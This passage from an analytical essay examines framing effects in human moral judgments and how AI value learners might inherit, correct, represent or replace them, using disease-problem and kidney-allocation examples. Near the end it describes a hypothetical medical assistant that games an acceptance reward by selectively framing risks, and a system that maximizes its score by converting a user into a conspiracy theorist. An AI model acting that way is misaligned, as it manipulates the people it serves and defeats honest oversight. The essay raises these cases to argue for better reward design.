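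More stable decisions were not always more accurate. On conflicts between social roles, VALIGN raised Qwen's accuracy under all three kinds of framing, by up to 16.5 percentage points, but lowered Llama's by 5 to 14 points. Mistral's accuracy fell by 18.8 points under value-laden framing. Hwang and colleagues suggest the model's own values may conflict with the obligations these tasks test. VALIGN derives its value direction from the model's description of itself, so it can't correct a model whose values are wrong.

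The projection may also discard information, because urgency is often a good reason to treat one patient before another. Accuracy on one set of triage cases rose slightly, which is mildly reassuring, but it remained between 46% and 54%, about chance for a choice between two patients.

### Rewarding better arguments

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tested whether a model trained to argue well also judges more consistently, using a small version of Gemma 4, in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties.

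The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned ethical standpoint, such as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair of its own arguments in both orders. If the winner changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training made the model more likely to write arguments like the winners, and the researchers tested the trained model on other dilemmas, advice posts and fables.

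| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to order, but its moral judgment didn't improve. It used more words such as "must" and "should" and conceded less to the other side. It was also more likely to accept a user's framing, in the sense of taking the user's assumptions for granted. If someone asks how to make a selfish sister apologise, for example, such a model offers tactics without asking whether the sister did anything wrong. This is a different weakness from changing a verdict when the same outcome is described in terms of people who "die" instead of people who are "saved", but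 it also gives whoever writes the question influence over the answer.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts builds on the premises in the prompt because that is the easiest way to reach one. Prompting alone produced a more extreme version of the same pattern. When they put four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt, its verdicts changed with order only 2.1% of the time, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts.

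Training made the model's verdicts on dilemmas steadier, but it had the opposite effect when the model compared arguments written by people. The model's preference changed with the order of the arguments 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training. A developer who used the trained model to label preference data would get more order effects than before.

The rise in framing acceptance is small, and the model scored its own answers on that measure. Acceptance also rose, by 4.3 percentage points, when a larger Gemma model that took no part in training did the scoring. The researchers ran each version of the training only once, on one small model, so larger models might behave differently. But order sensitivity fell and framing acceptance rose in all three versions, so the result is less likely to be an accident of a single run.

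### What to measure besides consistency

A model that answers "no" to everything never changes its answer when someone reorders the options, paraphrases the case or describes it by its good side. Reversing the question exposes this habit, because the model rejects both "should" and "should not". A model that always recommends inaction passes even that test. A low flip rate is therefore informative only alongside other measures:

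| Test | Failure that it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Reword the case and keep the facts | The verdict follows the wording |
| Reverse the question | The model favours a word such as "no" |
| Change a fact that matters | The model gives the same verdict whatever the facts |
| Use cases on which nearly everyone agrees | The verdicts are consistent but wrong |
| Include an unsupported assumption | The model accepts whatever the user takes for granted |

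To test whether a model responds to facts that matter, a developer could vary the number of people the sure programme saves from 50 to 500, leave the gamble as it is, and present every version in both wordings. A model that always recommends the gamble would have a flip rate of zero, but it would do so even when the sure programme saves 500 of the 600 people. A better model would switch to the sure programme once it saved enough people, and that number would be the same in both wordings.

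The developer should run these tests before and after applying any of the methods above. If reframing then changes fewer verdicts while relevant facts change just as many, the method has removed some framing sensitivity. If both numbers fall, it may only have made the model less likely to change its verdicts for any reason. The tests can't determine whether the switch should come at 150 survivors or at 250, because people who agree on every fact can still disagree about how much risk to take with other people's lives.

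## Should a value learner inherit framing sensitivity, correct it or represent it?

A developer who has measured a framing effect in people's moral judgments still has to decide how the system should handle it. The system could inherit the effect, correct it by aiming at what people would judge under better conditions, or represent it by keeping a separate answer for each description of a case. A fourth position is that the system should follow agreed standards instead of anyone's preferences. Defenders of these positions disagree mainly about who may decide which human judgments count.

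### Inherit: take the judgments as they come

People reveal their values only indirectly, through choices, ratings and arguments, all of which respond to some description of the case. Anyone who overrules a judgment therefore needs another source of authority, which in practice is often the developer's own opinion.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) raises three questions about correcting human feedback for psychological effects. Do the "true" values behind the feedback correspond to anything real? Might the correction remove valuable information? Could someone abuse it to get rid of inconvenient feedback?

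There is already some evidence on the first two questions. Nobody has shown that a frame-free preference lies behind every reversal, and removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms made the collective verdicts stricter. The third question is easy to underestimate because abuse can look like good practice. Suppose 60 of 100 raters reject a chatbot reply that presses users to buy a subscription. The company's bias detector attributes 40 of these rejections to an exaggerated fear of loss, and the company discards them. Now 40 of the remaining 60 raters, or 67%, approve of the reply, and the company records the change as debiasing.

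Horter and colleagues answer the worry about paternalism by saying they let a language model reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that although mental shortcuts save people effort, this is no reason to build them into a model whose advice people may accept with little questioning. This answer is good for probability puzzles but falls short for the disease problem, because the experiments show that people are inconsistent without showing which of their two answers is less rational.

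Removing a bias may not improve decisions. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question two assumptions behind debiasing: that cognitive biases don't help people, and that a model without them is neutral. A physician may describe a treatment by its survival rate because it compares well with the alternatives, which helps the patient decide. And if a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and could turn towards one, neither staying on course nor turning is neutral. Dentella and colleagues suggest that developers could keep the biases that work well in practice, but point out that somebody would have to decide what counts as working well, and that the answer would vary between settings.

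Their argument is stronger for some biases than for others. It shows that training omission bias out of a self-driving car means taking a side on a moral question. But it gives no reason for an AI adviser to a health ministry to reverse its recommendation when an official replaces "200 will be saved" with "400 will die", if both know that the two descriptions are equivalent.

Inheriting framing sensitivity also gives the developer more power than its defenders suggest. Someone has to word the task, and in the disease problem the wording decides which programme wins. The list of options can matter too, even if no individual is sensitive to framing. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins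 with 48% of first choices. Standard RLHF can have a similar weakness, because some versions implicitly use a points system that handles near-duplicate options badly, and chatbots often produce near-duplicate replies.

A defender can reply that choosing a wording gives a developer less power than choosing which answers to discard, and that outsiders can check the wording more easily if the developer publishes the task. That is a good reason to keep every answer in the data, but not a reason for the system's advice to change with the wording. A developer can keep all the answers and still build a system that gives the same recommendation for both descriptions.

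### Correct: aim at the judgment people would reach

The idea of correcting moral judgments by imagining a better judge is much older than machine learning. In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, has no personal stake or passion, and judges consistently, but is otherwise a normal human being. By definition, a consistent observer would not reverse its judgment between equivalent frames.

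In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposed a related idea as a goal for a powerful AI system. The system would act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. "Extrapolated" refers to this imagined improvement. "Coherent" means that the system acts where people's improved wishes converge and holds back where they diverge. Instead of imagining a single impartial judge, as Firth does, Yudkowsky starts with existing people and asks what they would want if they improved by their own standards.

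People's behaviour supports this position. Someone who asks for advice usually wants more than their first reaction repeated back, and many people withdraw one of their answers to the disease problem once they see both descriptions. Because this kind of correction relies on the person's own standards, it is less paternalistic than replacing their judgment with the developer's.

A modest version seems possible with existing methods. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe systems that would model a person as a reasoner with limited time and information, then infer what they would want after more thought. Such a system would give more weight to decisions made after longer deliberation. This could backfire on hard moral cases. In the smaller kidney study, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so giving slow answers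 more weight would favour the unusual ones.

A deeper difficulty is that people have to consider the descriptions in some order. Suppose someone considers the "saved" description of the disease problem first. She chooses the sure programme, asks herself why, and adopts the principle that nobody should gamble with lives they can secure. When she reaches the "die" description, she applies the principle and chooses the sure programme again. If she had started with "die", she might have adopted the principle that nobody should accept certain deaths while there is a chance of saving everyone, and chosen the gamble under both descriptions. Either way she ends up informed, reflective and consistent, but her principle depends on which description she considered first.

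David Sobel raised a similar problem in 1994 for theories that define a person's good as what they would want with full information. If someone sampled possible lives one after another to learn what each was like, the earlier lives would affect how they experienced the later ones.

Nobody has shown that longer reflection, such as months of thought and discussion, would bring people with different starting points to agree. Defenders of correction can point out that experiments such as Schwitzgebel and Cushman's have tested only brief reflection, but that only removes one piece of evidence against convergence.

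A better reply is to imagine the reflection happening in many orders and keep only the conclusions reached in every one. This extends Yudkowsky's demand for agreement between people to the different ways one person might think a question through. It would probably preserve the judgment that saving 500 people for certain is better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. It might produce no conclusion about the original problem, and the developer would then need some other way to decide.

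Reflection also can't settle every change in what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish learning from changes caused by drift, an act of will, or adaptation to an oppressive or addictive environment. After any of these other changes, the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so an instruction to follow informed preferences doesn't determine which to follow. And because no one can observe a person's idealized judgment, it is hard to catch a developer who gets it wrong or pretends to have found it, which is again Conitzer and colleagues' third question.

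### Represent: keep the frame and admit the gap

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish answers that contain no information about values from answers that are informative only while the framing stays fixed. A system that represents framing sensitivity keeps the second kind and stores each answer with its framing. It does not treat the answer under either framing as the real one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe preferential gaps, where a person neither prefers one option nor finds the two equally good. A single reward per option can't express such a gap. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Equal rewards would misdescribe this person as indifferent, in which case any small improvement to one option should settle the choice.

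An interval describes the gap better. With β = 1, the advantage of the sure programme over the gamble runs from −1.27 with the "die" wording to +0.94 with the "saved" wording. If a small improvement adds 0.1 to the sure programme, the interval becomes −1.17 to +1.04, which still includes zero, so the system doesn't rank the two. The system recommends the sure programme only when the improvement exceeds 1.27, because the whole interval is then above zero. Until then, it can show the user both descriptions, explain that people's answers depend on them, and ask which considerations matter most to them.

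The width of the interval depends on which descriptions the developer includes. In DeKay's experiment, most people chose the sure option under both standard descriptions, so a system that used only those would recommend it. But one of his selective descriptions led 82% to choose the gamble, and a system that also included that description would make no recommendation. Anyone who wanted to prevent a recommendation could look for one sufficiently slanted wording. The developer can exclude slanted wordings, but only by judging which descriptions are fair, and that brings back some of the power this position was meant to avoid.

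Staying silent also does harm when somebody has to act. If a health ministry adopts neither programme, all 600 people die, which is worse than the expected result of either. Carroll and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared eight objectives for systems that can change what their users want. Every objective either led to undesirable influence on users in some cases or was so cautious that doing nothing was the only optimal behaviour in many settings. They studied preferences that change over time, not answers that differ between two wordings, but in both cases a rule that requires approval from every version of a person can lead to inaction.

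One answer is to separate uncertainty about values from the decision procedure. The system can report that people's judgments don't settle the question, while the institution follows a fallback it chose in advance, such as a vote, a lottery or a named official's decision. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for the related reason that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count when someone changes. The fallback still needs its own justification, and a default of doing nothing when in doubt would reintroduce omission bias.

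### Change the target: standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences are the right target for most AI systems. They argue that a system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general assistant, for example, should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another, but object to using them for choices where people can't or won't make such trades.

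Roles are an attractive way to handle framing because they can come with procedures. A triage nurse shouldn't treat patients differently because one report gives survival rates and another gives death rates. Her protocol specifies what to measure and how to use it, and she would be doing her job badly if she based her decision on the wording instead.

People have to agree on the protocol, but their views about protocols may also depend on wording. Negotiation offers some protection, because opponents of a proposal have good reason to point out how its wording favours the other side. A rater who sees only one description has nobody to do this for her. But negotiation protects only the people who take part, and a well-organized group may win the argument over wording as well as substance.

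Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*. They warn against training a system to match observed human behaviour, because unrepresentative samples and people's tendencies to agree and to prefer the first or last option distort even large datasets. They would rather start from explicit axioms, arguing that people are fairly good at stating rational principles but bad at following them. For instance, people who prefer x to y and y to z generally accept that they should prefer x to z, yet their choices often violate this principle.

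Their own example compares two ways of selecting words from the same language model, GPT-2 XL. One method produced text that was statistically closer to human writing, with a similarity score of 87.2 against 82.8. But human evaluators judged the other method's text more coherent 66% of the time, and a measure that directly rewards coherence and variety also favored it. The result shows that imitation can miss what people want. It gives weaker support for relying on axioms, because the researchers used people's observed preferences to decide which method was better.

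Axioms can also hide a framing effect. Rodemann and colleagues recommend a procedure that skips any pair of options whose ranking is already implied by the person's earlier answers. Suppose someone would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the first two questions compare A with B and then B with C, the program infers that A beats C, skips that question, and ranks A first. If they compare B with C and then C with A, it ranks B first. The result is always consistent, but it depends on the order of the questions, and the skipped question is the one that would have revealed the conflict.

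The corresponding axiom for framing is that equivalent descriptions should get the same verdict. Most people would probably accept it. A system that follows the axiom can recommend either the sure programme or the gamble, but it must recommend the same one whether the outcomes are described as people who will be "saved" or people who will "die".

### Do written principles avoid the problem?

AI companies already train models on written standards. In the original version of constitutional AI, which Conitzer and colleagues summarize, a language model repeatedly draws a principle from a list and revises its answer to follow it. Another model then reads two answers to the same prompt, labelled (A) and (B), along with some of the principles. The probability it gives each answer becomes training data for a reward model.

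This procedure removes human raters from one stage, along with their sensitivity to the wording of the rating task. Wording and presentation can still affect the result, however. The model that compares the answers may favour a label or a position, as several models did in Oh and Demberg's tests, and somebody has to choose the wording of the principles. Conitzer and colleagues note that the method's inventors described choosing their principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way". Ghafouri and colleagues doubt such principles as well as ratings, because both rest on human judgments that may not be stable.

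The newest documents rely less on short rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains why the models should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

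Giving a model the reasons for its rules should make it less dependent on exact wording. A model that knows a rule exists to protect patients has grounds to apply it the same way to "90% survive" and "10% die". But reasons are also stated in words, and broad words leave old disputes unresolved. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. How a model interprets "actions" could determine how much omission bias it shows. If it excluded omissions, it would count the person who dies when it diverts a trolley and ignore the five who die when it doesn't. If it counted a refusal to act as an action, it would compare one death with five.

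Worked examples could show which reading a company intends, provided they cover cases where the readings differ. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations point the same way. Such examples can't teach a model, or a human reader, what to do when the considerations conflict.

So written principles move much of the problem into their own wording, but that is a better place for it. The public can read a principle and object to it, which nobody can do with the unrecorded instructions behind a hundred thousand labels. Developers can also test each principle by writing five versions that lawyers and philosophers consider equivalent, training or prompting a model with each, and counting how many verdicts change. If many change, the principle is too vague to settle those cases, and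 the company should clarify it.

### Predicting a framing effect without adopting it

A system can predict how people respond to frames without responding the same way itself. Its predictions of what people will choose should take into account both the facts and the wording, but its recommendations should depend only on the facts, including anything the wording reveals about the speaker's situation or wishes. If an official describes the same programmes by how many people will die instead of how many will be saved, and nothing else changes, the system should predict a different public reaction but recommend the same programme.

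Predicting framing effects is useful in its own right because it improves a system's explanations. A system that predicts a patient will find "90% survive" reassuring and "10% die" alarming can give both figures, for example "of 100 people who have this operation, 90 are alive after five years and 10 have died". A system that did not model framing might use only one wording and influence the patient without anyone intending it.

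The same knowledge also makes manipulation easier. Suppose a company rewards a medical assistant whenever patients accept its advice. The assistant can learn to mention the chance of survival when it recommends surgery and the chance of death when it advises against surgery. Its approval ratings rise without it ever stating a falsehood. Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob shows how such an incentive works over time. The system loses 100 points for showing Bob conspiracy theories, judged by his original standards. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, it gains 100 points for each further one, judged by his new standards. If the interaction lasts more than two steps, a system that maximizes its total score will always convert him.

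The developer's choice of reward therefore matters as much as the system's knowledge. The company could check whether patients understand the risks and would make the same choice after reading the other description, instead of counting acceptances. This fits human agency, a value in OpenAI's Spec that Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Dentella and colleagues' physician is a borderline case. A hopeful description may comfort a patient who has already decided on the treatment, but if the patient is still deciding, it also pushes them toward accepting.

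### One kidney, two patients

The four positions diverge when a system has to help make an urgent decision. Suppose a transplant service wants a tool to advise which of two patients should receive a kidney. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the kidney still works after five years | 90% | 80% |
| Chance that it has failed by then | 10% | 20% |
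| Time on the waiting list | 2 years | 6 years |

The first two rows contain the same information. But a 90% chance of success looks fairly close to an 80% chance, while a 20% risk of failure is twice a 10% risk. Among members of the public who judge the pair, 44% choose A after reading the chances of success, and 64% do after reading the chances of failure.

A tool that *inherits* these judgments recommends B to a hospital whose records give success rates and A to a hospital whose records give failure rates. Its defenders can say that it follows public opinion in both places, but the patients can fairly complain that who got the kidney depended on a software setting. The service could make every hospital use the same form, but then whoever designs the form makes the decision.

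To *correct* the judgments, the service gives a new group both rates, explains how years of waiting affect a patient's health, and lets them discuss the case for a day. Suppose 57% choose A if they discuss the medical results first, and 47% do if they discuss the waiting time first. The gap has halved, but which patient the majority chooses still depends on the order of discussion. The service can either pick the order, and so decide the patient itself, or accept that reflection hasn't produced an answer.

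To *represent* the judgments, the developer uses many such pairs to estimate how much extra chance of success people would give up for a patient who has waited a year longer. They would give up 3 percentage points when they read success rates and 2 points when they read failure rates. B has waited four years longer, which is worth 12 points under the success wording and 8 under the failure wording. A's advantage is 10 points, so the tool reports that this case depends on the description. The tool can still make a recommendation for many other pairs. If A's advantage were 15 points, it would recommend A under both wordings, and if it were 5 points, it would recommend B.

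Asking the person doesn't work here, because the two patients have opposite interests. A committee could decide, but a donated kidney doesn't stay usable for long. Conitzer and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by McElfresh and co-authors in which people became indecisive when their input on kidney allocation had moral consequences. The service therefore needs a rule for close cases before they arise.

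*Changing the target* means writing that rule with patients, doctors and the public. One draft gives the kidney to whoever has waited longest, unless it is at least a quarter more likely to work in the other patient. It is only 12.5% more likely to work in A, so B receives it. Another draft makes the exception when the kidney is at least a quarter less likely to fail in the other patient. It is 50% less likely to fail in A, so A receives it. A committee might approve either draft without noticing that the other would give the kidney to a different patient, and the framing effect would then be part of official policy.

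Measuring the advantage in percentage points solves this part of the problem, because A's advantage is 10 points whether the rule mentions success or failure. The rule still has to set a number of points for each extra year of waiting, and the represented judgments support any number from 2 to 3. A rule that gave 5 points per year would sometimes send the kidney to the longer-waiting patient when most people would choose the other patient under both wordings, so the service would need a separate argument for it. The public's judgments don't settle which number within the range to use, so the service has to choose one openly and apply it to everyone.

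If it settles on 2.2 points, B's extra wait is worth 8.8 points and A receives the kidney. The tool then has to help a doctor explain the decision to B. It can predict that "twice as likely to fail" will sound like a judgment of B's body and that "80 in 100 still work" will make the refusal hard to understand, so it gives the doctor both figures and the rule.
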